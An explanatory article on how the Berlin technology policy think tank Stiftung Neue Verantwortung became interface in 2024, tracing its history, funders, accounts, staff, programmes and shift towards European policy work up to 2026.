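# How Stiftung Neue Verantwortung became interface in 2024

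## The organisation before the new name, 2008 to 2023

interface is a think tank in Berlin that works on technology policy. Its standing research areas, which interface calls programmes, are cybersecurity, platform regulation, AI governance, the global chip industry, and digital rights and government surveillance. Its staff write papers for politicians and civil servants, brief them on new technology and speak at parliamentary hearings. The name dates from 2024. For the sixteen years before that, the organisation was Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (roughly "New Responsibility Foundation"), or SNV for short.

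When SNV took its new name, it promised to grow from a German think tank into a European one. It had remade itself once before, around 2015, and by 2020 ministries in three other European countries were already paying it for research.

### A year in Berlin for young professionals

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) began in 2008, during the financial crisis, and was more like a fellowship scheme than a research institute. Young people from companies, ministries, universities and civil society groups joined for a year, worked together on a social question, published their ideas and got to know one another. On its old FAQ page, SNV said the aim was to enable them "to take responsibility for pressing social challenges", which partly explains the name.

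The founding organisations were the engineering academy acatech, the Federation of German Industries (BDI), the union of the German academies of sciences, the national sports confederation and the headhunting firm Egon Zehnder. Funding came from companies and businesspeople, including Bosch, the utility EnBW, the banknote printer Giesecke & Devrient, Beisheim Holding and the industrialist Friedhelm Loh. Lars Zimmermann, Tobias Leipprand and Timo Noetzel ran SNV until 2014. Zimmermann was spokesman of the board, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation. Leipprand had come from the consultancy McKinsey. According to his biography from the business school WHU, he set up a development programme at SNV for more than 100 executives.

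SNV's call for applications for the 2010–2011 project *Neue Vermögenskultur* ("a new culture of wealth") shows how the scheme worked. The project was to find out what might persuade wealthy Germans to put private money into social causes, on top of paying their taxes. SNV wanted a group of bankers, wealth managers, ministry officials, parliamentary staff, academics, journalists and people from charities. The group would then make recommendations to politicians, public administrators and the non-profit sector.

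One fellow and nine associates from the previous year's intake wrote *Zehn Thesen für eine politische Partei mit Zukunft* (2010), ten theses on how German parties could stop losing members. The paper proposed trial memberships, a mentor for every newcomer and event calendars that people could load into their own software. One thesis dealt with the internet, and most of the others with matters such as local branches, youth work and the training of party officials.

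Other groups took on power grids, urban industrial policy and European social policy. Sebastian Gallander, a fellow in 2011 and 2012, worked on social mobility and explains the project in an interview in Speth and Zimmer's *Pragmatische Lösungen für gesellschaftliche Probleme* (2015). SNV also wrote about German policy towards Europe before it specialised in technology. Its policy brief *Deutsche Europapolitik auf dem Prüfstand* (2014), which is still on interface's website, argued that Germany and Europe could preserve their prosperity and security only by moving closer together.

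### The turn to technology

At the end of 2014 the board changed and Anna Wohlfarth became sole head. Stefan Heumann later served on the board with her. In 2015 the executive committee accepted a management proposal to make SNV an expert organisation on the politics of technological change, the area in which, by its own account, its method had worked best. A permanent staff from several disciplines replaced the one-year associates. In its text on the renaming, interface dates this change to 2014, when the leadership changed, but its "about" page gives 2015, the year of the formal decision.

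In its old self-description, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung justified the new SNV by arguing that Germany had plenty of good institutes for foreign, economic and environmental policy, but nothing comparable for new technologies. interface still describes this as an attempt to fill a gap in the "German think tank market". *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV)*, a profile by the energy transition news service Clean Energy Wire, describes the organisation as developing ideas on how "German politics" can shape technological change.

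SNV kept mixing people from different sectors and turned this into a two-stage working method. Staff first did a "research sprint", a quick analysis of a problem with rough ideas for solving it. In the second stage, which SNV called "radical testing", they put the ideas to outsiders from government, business, universities and civil society, dropped the ones that failed and reworked the rest, repeatedly if necessary.

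In 2016 SNV had 17 staff, 14 of them working on policy content, and a budget of €1.2 million. Eight non-profit foundations, including the Robert Bosch Stiftung, Stiftung Mercator and the Open Society Foundations, paid about 70 percent of it. Companies paid another 20 percent, and ministries, universities and other public bodies the remaining 10. Companies had financed the organisation in 2008, but by 2016 no single company could give more than 5 percent of the budget. Beisheim Holding, one of the first donors, still covered the rent for the offices on Potsdamer Platz.

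### An association that called itself a foundation

SNV was a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*, or e.V.), a non-profit legal form run by its members. It had no endowment, whereas a "Stiftung" in the usual German sense is capital that someone gives for a set purpose, with a board spending the returns. SNV explained on its FAQ page that it chose to be an association because that form needs no capital and involves little legal cost or paperwork, and that it used the word "Stiftung" to underline that its work was not for profit. German usage allows this because the word covers several legal forms.

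SNV had only nine members in July 2023, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2023). In the same entry, SNV declared that it belonged to one organisation itself, the national association of German foundations. interface's current list also has nine members: acatech, the union of academies, the Olympic sports confederation, Egon Zehnder, a communications consultancy and four private individuals. The BDI is the only founding organisation not on the list.

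SNV had no endowment, so it had to raise money continually. It acknowledged in its funding report for 2019 that most of its money was for specific projects lasting one to three years. Its research areas therefore depended to a fair degree on what foundations and ministries would pay for, even though SNV barred funders from choosing its topics or influencing its findings.

### Work for a German audience

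SNV's best-known German work concerned the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), the foreign intelligence service. Thorsten Wetzling, who led its project on surveillance and digital fundamental rights, argued for stricter controls on the BND when parliament reformed the BND law in 2016, and again in 2020 after a court judgment put the law back on the agenda. An SNV study that year called for one central body to oversee all of Germany's intelligence services. Among the articles that the digital rights news site netzpolitik.org files under its keyword for SNV, one urges the governing coalition to limit the intelligence services' automated data analysis, and another describes how freely those services can obtain commercial data from smartphone apps.

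In 2019, SNV produced the report *Digitalisierung braucht Zivilgesellschaft* ("digitalisation needs civil society") with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the Robert Bosch Stiftung and PHINEO, a non-profit consultancy. The four partners wanted to prepare charities and other civil society groups in Germany for digital change. The Bertelsmann Stiftung published the report and a follow-up discussion paper, in which the partners suggested closer cooperation between ministries and a trial of a shared fund drawing on several sectors. SNV also published on broadband, IT security and the effects of automation on jobs.

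Much of SNV's contact with politicians also took place in Berlin. SNV stated in the lobby register that members of parliament and ministry staff came to it with questions about its publications, that its experts testified before parliamentary committees, and that its staff sought meetings to learn what officials needed. It reported spending between €110,001 and €120,000 on this work in 2022, with 11 to 20 employees involved. The register does not cover contacts with EU institutions, so the entry does not show how much SNV was doing in Brussels at the time.

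### Budgets and funders, 2019 to 2022

Every year, SNV published a list of its funders and the amounts they paid. The last column of the table below shows the total paid by Swedish, Finnish and Dutch ministries and agencies.

| Year | Total in SNV's funding report | Number of funders | From Swedish, Finnish and Dutch state bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €1.62 million | 22 | none |
| 2020 | €2.14 million | 24 | €62,008 |
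| 2021 | €2.46 million | 38 | €72,926 |
| 2022 | €2.01 million | no reliable count | €97,539 |

The 2022 row needs care because Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) left the previous year's introduction above the new table of funders when it put the table online. A reader who looks only at the text will mistake the 2021 budget of €2.46 million for the 2022 budget. The list of company donations also contains an error. Its three amounts add up to €56,864, but SNV gives a total of €35,850. The wrong amount is probably the €31,014.10 listed for the IT security firm HiSolutions, which is exactly what the accountancy firm KPMG gave in 2021. If HiSolutions gave €10,000, as it had the year before, the amounts match SNV's total.

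The annual accounts are a better guide to the size of the organisation. SNV's *Gewinn- und Verlustrechnung* (2024), the profit and loss account for 2023, also gives figures for 2022, when income was about €2.27 million, including the value of unfinished work. Staff cost €1.77 million that year, more than three quarters of all spending, and SNV ended the year with a surplus of €5,478. The income in the accounts is about €267,000 higher than the total in the funders' table. Part of the difference may arise because the table lists contributions by funder, while the accounts include everything the association earned.

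SNV already had large foreign funders in 2019. According to its *Financial Transparency (2019)* (2021), the biggest were Luminate (part of the group of organisations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar), the Open Society Foundations and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, in that order. Together they provided 44 percent of that year's budget. The following year, these three and Omidyar Network provided almost half. The grants paid for work on data and disinformation in Germany as well as on cross-border subjects, and some of the money was core funding for the whole organisation. American funding is therefore poor evidence that SNV had an international audience.

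By then, little of the budget came from companies. Their share was 12 percent in 2019, 2 percent in 2020 and 10 percent in 2021. SNV allowed companies to support only the organisation as a whole, never a single topic. It restated this rule in its funding report for 2021, but the same report listed €83,014 from the security software maker Avast for work on digital fundamental rights.

### The first ministries from abroad

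SNV's work had begun to extend beyond Germany well before the name change. The European Commission paid it €75,583 in 2019 for work on international cybersecurity policy. By 2020 the Open Society Foundations were funding a European Intelligence Oversight Network, in the same field as SNV's proposals on the BND.

Foreign governments began funding Stiftung Neue Verantwortung in 2020. In its report for that year, the organisation named the Swedish and Finnish foreign ministries and the Dutch economics ministry as first-time partners and presented them as an expansion of its cooperation in Europe. All three funded the same line of research, on the geopolitics of technology supply chains. Sweden gave €44,728, the Netherlands €16,452 and Finland €828, together about 3 percent of the budget. Finland's contribution grew to some €44,000 in 2021, a third of it listed separately under the agency responsible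 for the country's emergency supplies. Neither Sweden nor Finland was among the funders in 2022, by which time the Netherlands had become by far the largest contributor of the three.

The Dutch grant of 2022 has the fullest public description. SNV had to declare it in the register of the German Bundestag, which lists public grants in bands, in this case €90,001 to €100,000. SNV's own table gives the exact figure, €97,538.62. The project mapped the global value chain for semiconductors, the sequence of steps and suppliers that turns a design into a finished chip, along with the research, regulation and investment around it. SNV then had to assess Europe's position in that chain and identify which dependencies on others were dangerous for Europe's technological competitiveness, national security or "open strategic autonomy", an EU term for being able to act independently while staying open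 to trade. From this, SNV was to develop recommendations for making Europe more competitive while taking account of security risks and relations with other countries.

That was European policy research, commissioned from outside Germany two years before SNV changed its name. It accounted for about 5 percent of the money in SNV's table for 2022. Three German public funders, the Foreign Office, the federal culture commissioner and the development agency GIZ, together gave more than four times as much. Part of the Foreign Office's grant went to research on the same semiconductor value chain. That research was also meant to strengthen Europe's chip industry, but SNV was to address its recommendations to the German government.

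## The announcement and the change of name in 2024

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (2024) announced on 31 January that it would become interface "in a few months". The short text on SNV's website was mostly about strategy. The new name appeared late in the text, as "one of the most visible steps" of the year.

### What SNV announced

SNV began with the lesson of the previous ten years that no country can deal with the challenges of technology alone, especially in Europe. It gave no example and mentioned neither the EU nor any particular law. The argument is more convincing for online platforms, semiconductors and AI than for intelligence services. By January 2024 the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Chips Act, which supports the semiconductor industry. EU negotiators had also reached a political agreement on the AI Act. Anyone who wanted to influence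 such laws had to reach people well beyond Berlin. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the German parliament still writes the law for the BND, the foreign intelligence service that was the subject of SNV's best-known work.

Luisa Seeling, who is in charge of writing, editing and publishing at interface, later gave a more concrete reason in *Meet the Residents*, an interview for the newsletter of Publix, the Berlin media centre where interface now has its office. She said the work had at first been largely about Germany but was becoming more European, particularly because of important regulations such as the AI Act.

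SNV also said in the announcement that its experts had already started working across Europe on AI, platforms, cybersecurity, surveillance and chips. This was true, but the small sums it received from the European Commission and foreign ministries show that the work was on a modest scale.

The main goal was to turn SNV into a "fully-fledged European Think Tank". SNV did not define the phrase, but it promised more research beyond Germany and policy advice for a wider European audience. It did not mention offices abroad, publications in other languages or new funders.

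Stiftung Neue Verantwortung also promised to move into new research areas, but did not name any. It said it would recruit "new talent", without giving the number of posts or saying where the new staff would work. It wanted to build communities and networks of experts, which it was already doing with its European Intelligence Oversight Network. More concretely, it promised a new email address, a redesigned website and a new look for its publications.

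SNV told its existing readers that its experts would stay closely involved in German policy debates and that it would remain independent and critical. It described the whole plan as building "a bigger house for a wider community" and invited questions and ideas.

SNV did not explain in the announcement how it would pay for its expansion, and it appears to have had little money to spare. According to its profit and loss account, it took in about €2.52 million in 2023, roughly €250,000 more than in 2022, but spent €1.89 million on staff and ended the year with a surplus of only €11,470.50. Any serious expansion would therefore need new grants.

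### How the explanation changed

After the change of name, interface published an English version of the announcement on its new website with few changes. It changed "will become interface" in the headline to "is now interface" and removed the notice about the email address and the redesign. The "growing community" that needed a name it could pronounce became a "growing international community". The old name remains in one sentence, where the organisation promises to "develop SNV" into a European think tank.

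The German page has a different text from the English one. On it, interface first asks why SNV is changing its name and answers that neither Germany nor any other European country can shape technological and social change sensibly by itself. It describes the move towards Europe as gradual, with staff working more and more often on ideas that cross borders. It also promises leading experts from neighbouring countries, which is more specific than the "new talent" mentioned in the English text.

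On the same page, interface calls the old name a *Zungenbrecher*, a tongue-twister, for many people outside the German-speaking world. It says that German debates on digital policy will remain "ein Fokus", one focus among others, and will benefit from the new direction. The page ends with a statement that other things are changing. The reassurance is warmer in the English version, although German readers had the most reason to worry about losing SNV's attention.

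On its "about us" page, interface says that governments and others wanted much more technical expertise over the past ten years, so SNV added programmes, hired more people and shifted its attention to European policy. It says this "led us to rebrand" and describes the new name as more suitable for an organisation with an international audience, but does not mention pronunciation.

In January 2024 SNV said that it had begun to work across Europe and that most of the expansion was still to come. On the "about us" page, the shift to Europe instead comes first and the new name follows from it. The funding records fit the January version better, since European work was growing before 2024 but was still a small part of what funders paid for. Even on the "about us" page, though, interface treats the expansion as unfinished and wants to become one of Europe's main centres of expertise on technology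 policy, with its headquarters in Berlin and staff across the continent. Neither the January announcement nor the German page gives a location for the headquarters.

In *Our Top Summer Picks and Latest Activities*, an interface newsletter from July 2025, Seeling wrote that the new name "reflects our evolving focus and European orientation".

### Did the strategy require a new name?

The practical and strategic reasons for the change of name are hard to separate completely. German speakers have no trouble saying "Stiftung Neue Verantwortung", so the name became a problem only when SNV wanted to reach people who do not speak German.

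SNV could still have pursued a European strategy without a new name. It had found European funders and partners under the old one, and its abbreviation, which it used in the announcement, needs no knowledge of German.

The long German name may still have made it harder to reach the "wider audience" that SNV was after, such as journalists and parliamentary assistants. Someone who hears the name once, on a panel in Brussels, may not be able to look it up afterwards, whereas ministry officials who commission a study on semiconductors will take the trouble to find the right institute. The argument is plausible, but interface offers no evidence for it, such as a survey of readers or an example of someone the name had put off.

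There were other good reasons to drop the old name, and interface mentions none of them. SNV depended on grants, but people abroad could easily assume from the word "Stiftung" that it gave them out. "Neue Verantwortung" recalled the fellowship scheme, which SNV had ended about nine years before the change of name.

The Internet Economy Foundation (IE.F), a German think tank on technology policy founded in 2016, also changed its name in 2024, becoming the Innovate Europe Foundation in October. Its old name was already English, so pronunciation can hardly have been the reason. Wagner and Parsons (2024), in *Reorientation of the IE.F as an independent voice for Europe's technological sovereignty*, attribute the change to the growing dominance of American and Chinese technology companies. Clark Parsons, the managing director, said the foundation therefore had to pursue digital sovereignty (less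 dependence on foreign technology) across Europe. He also pointed to the Draghi report on European competitiveness and plans for an EU commissioner for start-ups.

At the same time, the IE.F's founders, Ralph Dommermuth of United Internet and the former politician Friedbert Pflüger, gave up their posts, and Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the AI company Aleph Alpha, took over as chairman of the foundation board. Anna Wohlfarth, who ran SNV before the change, continues to run it as interface.

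The two organisations also have different ideas of whom they serve. Wagner and Parsons quote Pflüger as wanting the IE.F to stay committed to the interests of the European tech industry, while interface refuses money from companies that its policy proposals directly affect. But both took a new name to present themselves as European, and both had claimed some European role before.

### When SNV became interface

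The name change involved at least three steps, which could have happened on different dates. Under German law, an association's name is part of its statutes, so changing it requires three quarters of the votes cast by members, unless the statutes set a different rule. The new name becomes legally valid only when the local court enters it in the register of associations. The organisation can change its website and email addresses at any time.

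An archived copy of the website's English page shows that interface was using the new name and domain by 1 July 2024. The website therefore changed after 31 January and no later than 1 July.

The accounts for 2023 are dated 14 June 2024 and still have the name Stiftung Neue Verantwortung e.V. at the top. This suggests that the legal name had not yet changed, but does not prove it, because the association certainly had its old name in the year the accounts cover. The new name may also have appeared on the website before it was entered in the court register.

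The public change of name most likely happened in June 2024. That month fits both the "few months" of the January announcement and the newsletter of 14 July 2025, in which interface looked back on "the past twelve months" under its new name. interface's explanations of the change do not include the exact day or the dates of the members' vote and the court registration.

The legal change probably came before the summer of 2025. interface's *Legal Notice* gives the association's new full name with its old address in Ebertstraße, and the July newsletter describes the move from there to Publix as recent. The Berlin-Charlottenburg district court should have the exact date on file under the association's number, VR 27918 B, which is also in the notice.

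SNV remained the same association under its new name, interface. Its July 2023 entry in the lobby register of the Deutscher Bundestag has the number R003722 and a first registration date of 22 March 2022. The June 2026 entry for interface has the same number and date, and gives the old name in brackets after the new one. The telephone number and most of the description of the association's work are also the same. A newly founded association would have had to register again. Because SNV only changed its name, it did not have to transfer its contracts, grants or members to a new body.

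### The name, the tagline and the website

The full legal name is "interface – Tech analysis and policy ideas for Europe e.V." The second half, which is also the tagline, adds the references to policy work and Europe that are missing from "interface", a common word in computing. "For Europe" describes whom the work is for but doesn't specify where the organisation is based.

interface has not explained in these texts why it chose this particular word or who designed the new look, and the German press seems to have taken no notice of the renaming in 2024. An interface is a point where two systems meet, and the organisation describes its field as the intersection of technology and society, so that is probably the idea.

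The name is in lower case, even at the start of a sentence. interface does not always follow this itself, and its lobby register entry of 2026 uses both "Interface" and "interface". The tagline also varies. The association's name contains "Technology analysis" in *Financial Transparency*, interface's overview of its funding for 2024, but "Tech analysis" in the legal notice.

The new domain also reflected the change of direction. The organisation moved from stiftung-nv.de to interface-eu.org, and its email addresses changed with it. The "eu" may have had a practical purpose too, since many other organisations could want a domain called "interface".

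interface put a banner on its website that read "We have a new name – Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) is now interface." Its home page, *Tech analysis and policy ideas for Europe*, still included the words "formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung" in brackets when it carried news from October 2026, more than two years after the change. In the same sentence, interface calls itself "a European think tank", the description that SNV had set as a goal in January 2024.

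## What changed in programmes, staff, money and publications, 2024 to 2026

### Programmes

SNV had promised new research areas, and by 2026 interface had added one, AI governance. In April 2024, after the announcement but before the new name went online, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's web page *Experts* listed staff under five programmes: cybersecurity, platform regulation, chips, digital rights and surveillance, and data science. It listed nobody under an AI programme, although SNV had counted AI among its subjects in January.

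interface also has five programmes. Four of them existed in April 2024, some under slightly longer names. Data science is no longer on the list, but interface says it still has in-house technologists who collect data when research on a policy problem is lacking. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, was still paying for a "Data Science Unit" in 2025.

In more than two years interface has added only one programme, but AI has become the subject it writes about most. Of the 18 different papers it presented in its two newsletters and on its November home page in 2026, 11 deal with AI, covering the supply of skilled workers, computing power, start-ups and the EU's AI Act. Another German foundation, the Carl Zeiss Stiftung, helped pay for this growth with a grant for research on skilled workers in the "German and European" AI industry.

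### People and offices

The April 2024 page listed twelve people: nine policy researchers and technical experts, two data scientists and Anna Wohlfarth. The two 2026 newsletters feature twelve researchers and one fellow. Newsletters are not staff lists, so this count is rough, but it suggests that the research team is about as large as before.

interface's staff has changed a great deal since 2024. Wohlfarth and five of the researchers from that year are still there. The other six do not appear in either newsletter and have probably left. They include the entire platform regulation team, both data scientists and Jan-Peter Kleinhans, who directed the work on chips. interface recruited "new talent", as SNV had promised, but mostly to replace people.

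Three of the four people with "director" in their job titles are among the six. interface now prefers titles such as "lead" and "senior policy researcher", so it is hard to say whether the team has become more junior. Some of those who stayed have moved up, including Christina Rupp, a project manager in 2024 who now leads the work on international cybersecurity policy.

Several of the newcomers built their careers outside Germany:

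- Siddhi Pal, who leads the research on AI and labour markets, advised the British government's technology department, according to interface's *Siddhi Pal*.
- Jessica Galissaire came from the Paris think tank Renaissance Numérique in June 2025 and had earlier worked in Brussels, according to interface's *Jessica Galissaire*.
- Catherine Schneider worked for Mozilla and the UN Refugee Agency, according to interface's *Catherine Schneider*.
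- Jan Króliński, the fellow, coordinated Poland's part in EU Council meetings for the Polish prime minister's office, according to interface's *Jan Króliński*.

interface had promised German readers experts from neighbouring countries, and Galissaire and Króliński fit that description. Hiring internationally is easier than building the "diverse team based across the continent" that interface wants, however. Pal is the only one of these four with a known base outside Germany. The newsletter Workcode, which interviewed her about AI skills, places her in Brussels.

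Wohlfarth kept her post when the name changed. Stefan Heumann, her former colleague on the board, now sits on the advisory board. According to the lobby register of the Deutscher Bundestag, Wohlfarth was already SNV's only legal representative in July 2023, so Heumann had evidently left the management at least six months before the announcement. His move is therefore not evidence of a new course.

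The bodies around the management are still largely German. Eight of the ten advisory board members come from German companies, institutes and other organisations. The association had seven members in June 2026, two organisations fewer than in June 2024, according to the Bundestag's register, so the list of nine on interface's website is out of date. interface has stopped declaring membership of the national association of German foundations and now declares membership of Germany's National Cyber Security Council.

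The move to Publix, in the Neukölln district, kept interface in Berlin, and it gives no second address in the register.

### The accounts

interface made a small surplus in 2024 and another in 2025, according to the *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, its annual accounts for 2025, which also contain the 2024 figures. Its web page on finances could suggest a heavy loss in 2024, because it lists income of €1,856,207 and two different totals for expenses, €2,508,000 and €2,311,899.

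| Year | Income | Staff costs | Total costs | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.27 million | €1.77 million | €2.27 million | €5,478 |
| 2023 | €2.52 million | €1.89 million | €2.51 million | €11,471 |
| 2024 | €2.33 million | €1.80 million | €2.31 million | €16,083 |
| 2025 | €2.37 million | €1.73 million | €2.36 million | €7,771 |

The costs in the 2024 accounts add up to the lower of the two totals on the web page. The higher total is probably left over from 2023, when Stiftung Neue Verantwortung spent €2,507,465. The income on the web page is about €472,000 lower than in the accounts. A grant from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation was €471,000, so interface may have left it out by mistake, but the match could be a coincidence.

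Interface did not run a deficit, but it did not grow. Staff costs fell in both years after the announcement, and by 2025 interface was spending 11 percent less on salaries than SNV had in 2023. This is consistent with a team that replaced people without expanding.

interface was not as short of money as the tiny surpluses suggest. It began 2024 with about €851,000 in reserves, enough for roughly four months. At the end of that year it also held about €1.6 million in donations that it had not yet spent. By the end of 2025 this had fallen to €1.29 million.

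### Who pays for interface

interface had 27 funders in 2024. Hewlett gave the most, €606,000, and €471,000 of this was core funding. Luminate added €350,000 in core funding. Together with the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving and the Open Society Foundations, these two provided nearly half of the €2.7 million in interface's table of funders.

The public grants all came from Germany. The federal culture commissioner paid for work on platforms and the Foreign Office for work on cybersecurity. The table does not list the EU institutions or the Swedish, Finnish and Dutch ministries that had funded SNV. The only money from other European countries was about €9,000 in fees from a security institute in Geneva and the Brussels organisation Open Forum Europe. Although interface's funding is international, little of it has come from the rest of Europe under the new name.

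The amount each funder gave is less clear. The grants in the table add up to far more than the income on the same page, and many differ from the amounts interface reported to the Deutscher Bundestag for 2024.

| Funder | interface's website, 2024 | Lobby register, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Foundation | €606,000 | not named |
| Luminate | €350,000 | not named |
| Federal culture commissioner | €346,000 | €190,001–200,000 |
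| Stiftung Mercator | €305,000 | €580,001–590,000 |
| Foreign Office | €110,000 | €150,001–160,000 |
| Carl Zeiss Stiftung | €32,000 | €180,001–190,000 |

In the register, interface has to name any donor who gives more than 10 percent of all donations. Hewlett and Luminate would easily pass that mark on the website's figures. But the register lists total donations for 2024 as no more than €1.38 million, and the larger of the two amounts for each of the four foundations in the table add up to more than that. Timing may explain some of the differences, because a foundation can pay in one year for work that interface does in the next, and interface may not count all grants as donations.

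In its register entry for 2025, interface reported €1.61 to €1.62 million in donations. Mercator gave more than half of this, and Carl Zeiss gave €260,001 to €270,000. The Foreign Office was the only public body to give a grant of more than €10,000. It paid about as much as Carl Zeiss, for projects on UN cybersecurity norms and on Chinese cyber operations. These three German funders account for about 60 percent of the income in interface's 2025 accounts, if it counts grants the same way in the register and the accounts. On the same basis, the four German funders in the register for 2024 made up about 48 percent of that year's income. interface may therefore have become more dependent on German money since it changed its name.

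Companies provided only 1 percent of interface's income in 2024, according to the web page. The organisation still says that it does not use corporate money for individual projects, but it again lists an exception, this time €10,000 from HiSolutions for cybersecurity policy.

### What interface writes about

interface's publications are much more European than its finances. Of the six research papers on its home page in November 2026, five had a European subject. They dealt with chip cooperation between the EU and South Korea, the rules for ChatGPT under two EU laws, AI skills at work, the EU's use of UN cybersecurity norms, and European intelligence services. The sixth was about competition for AI workers in Germany.

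The newsletters also suggest a focus on Europe. Of the 18 papers, 12 are about Europe or the EU, one is about Germany, three are about other European countries and two are about worldwide developments. interface chose these papers for an international readership, so they may make its work look more European than it is.

Two of the three country studies are about Poland. For one, Króliński and Nicole Lemke interviewed Polish start-ups about AI factories, the EU's publicly funded computing centres for AI. According to Seeling (2026), in the summer newsletter, *2026 Nr. 2*, they argue that the centres should suit companies that put AI to practical use. In the other, Króliński examined Poland's plan to enforce the AI Act through one central authority. Most countries could instead divide enforcement among existing regulators. According to Seeling's (2026) summary in the spring newsletter, *2026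 Nr. 1*, Króliński thinks the Polish model could improve coordination and legal clarity, but asks whether the authority will have enough independence, money and knowledge of individual industries.

In the third study, Pal and Schneider found that Finland's heavy investment in computing power had not produced a comparable gain in AI talent, and concluded that infrastructure alone will not attract skilled workers. The study belongs to a series that also covers Germany and Italy, according to interface's *Our Analyses, Policy Briefs and other Publications*. A German think tank could have written any one of these papers, but the series is most useful to readers who want to compare European countries.

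SNV already worked on European subjects before it became interface. In 2022 it had five projects with public grants of more than €20,000, according to the Bundestag's register. Besides the chip research for the Dutch economics ministry and the German Foreign Office, they covered UN cybersecurity norms, cybersecurity exercises for individual countries and audits of online platforms' recommendation systems. The clearest difference in 2026 is that interface studies how particular EU countries apply European policy. But the five projects are not a full record of SNV's publications, so they cannot show how fast the balance shifted.

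interface has not abandoned German politics either. Much of this work no longer takes the form of research papers. In spring 2026 Sven Herpig sent the government a statement on its draft cybersecurity law, and Thorsten Wetzling discussed a leaked draft of the planned intelligence reform with the journalist Florian Flade. Julia Hess and Maria Nowicka met members of the Bundestag over breakfast to talk about computing power for AI. A count of papers alone misses all of this.

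Abroad, Hess and Nowicka held a workshop on chips in Seoul, Rupp spoke in Copenhagen, and Galissaire contributed to a European Commission panel on children's safety online. But more than half of the ten events in the summer newsletter took place in Germany or had a German host.

### Lobbying in Berlin

interface listed nine legislative projects in its June 2026 entry in the register of the Deutscher Bundestag. Three of them concern German law: the act that puts the EU's NIS-2 cybersecurity directive into effect, the reform of intelligence law and the draft law on active cyber defence. Five have European subjects:

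- the revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act
- the EU's role in a new UN process on cybersecurity
- the skills Europe needs for digital and green technology
- the effect of AI search summaries on the media
- the use of commercial data by European intelligence services

The ninth, on energy rules for large AI computing centres, does not specify whose legislation interface wants to change.

All the addressees listed in the register are German. interface sent papers on eight of the nine projects to members of the Bundestag, and in most cases also to federal ministries or the Chancellery. This shows little about its priorities, because interface could have sent the same papers to Brussels without having to register it.

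The register is still useful because it shows how interface takes European research to Berlin. On 25 February 2026, interface published *Who Powers Europe's Twin Transition?*, a study of green skills among AI workers, and sent a paper on the same subject to the Bundestag and two ministries. On 28 May it sent a 97-page paper on commercial data to the Chancellery, the Interior Ministry and members of the Bundestag, but its study of that subject did not appear on the home page until 16 June. Sending research to Berlin makes sense even for a European strategy, since Germany votes on EU laws and controls its own intelligence services.

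interface reported spending €30,001 to €40,000 on lobbying in 2025, about a third of what SNV had reported for 2022. This need not mean that it lost interest in Berlin. For 2022 the register counted every employee involved, whereas the 2025 figure is the equivalent of 0.3 full-time posts. A different way of counting may explain much of the drop in spending too.

### How others describe interface

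Reuters still called interface German two years after the name change. Sterling, in *Europe's tech 'liberation day'?*, a report of 4 June 2026 on the EU's technology sovereignty package, quotes Julia Hess "of interface, a German technology policy think-tank". Reuters could have called interface European, since Hess was commenting on European policy, but "German" is still accurate for an association with its headquarters in Berlin.

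Others have adopted the European label. Diplomatic Courier, an international affairs magazine, describes interface as "a European tech policy think tank" in its contributor profile of Siddhi Pal. Workcode calls it "Europe's premier think tank on digital policy". Both descriptions come from short introductions to Pal. Such texts often rely on information from the person or her employer, so they are weaker evidence of interface's reputation than a news agency's choice of words. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford omits "European" in its profile of Króliński and calls interface a "tech policy think tank".

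Journalists outside Germany consult interface on matters that have little to do with Germany. The New York Times quoted Galissaire on a French vote to keep children under 15 off social media, according to interface's *France Joins a Global Move Toward Restricting Social Media for Children*. She said the law was partly meant to push the EU into acting. Of the 22 media appearances listed in interface's two newsletters of 2026, six were in German outlets. The rest included the Financial Times, Bloomberg, Politico and Euronews. interface picked these examples itself, but they show that its researchers can reach an international audience, however journalists describe them.
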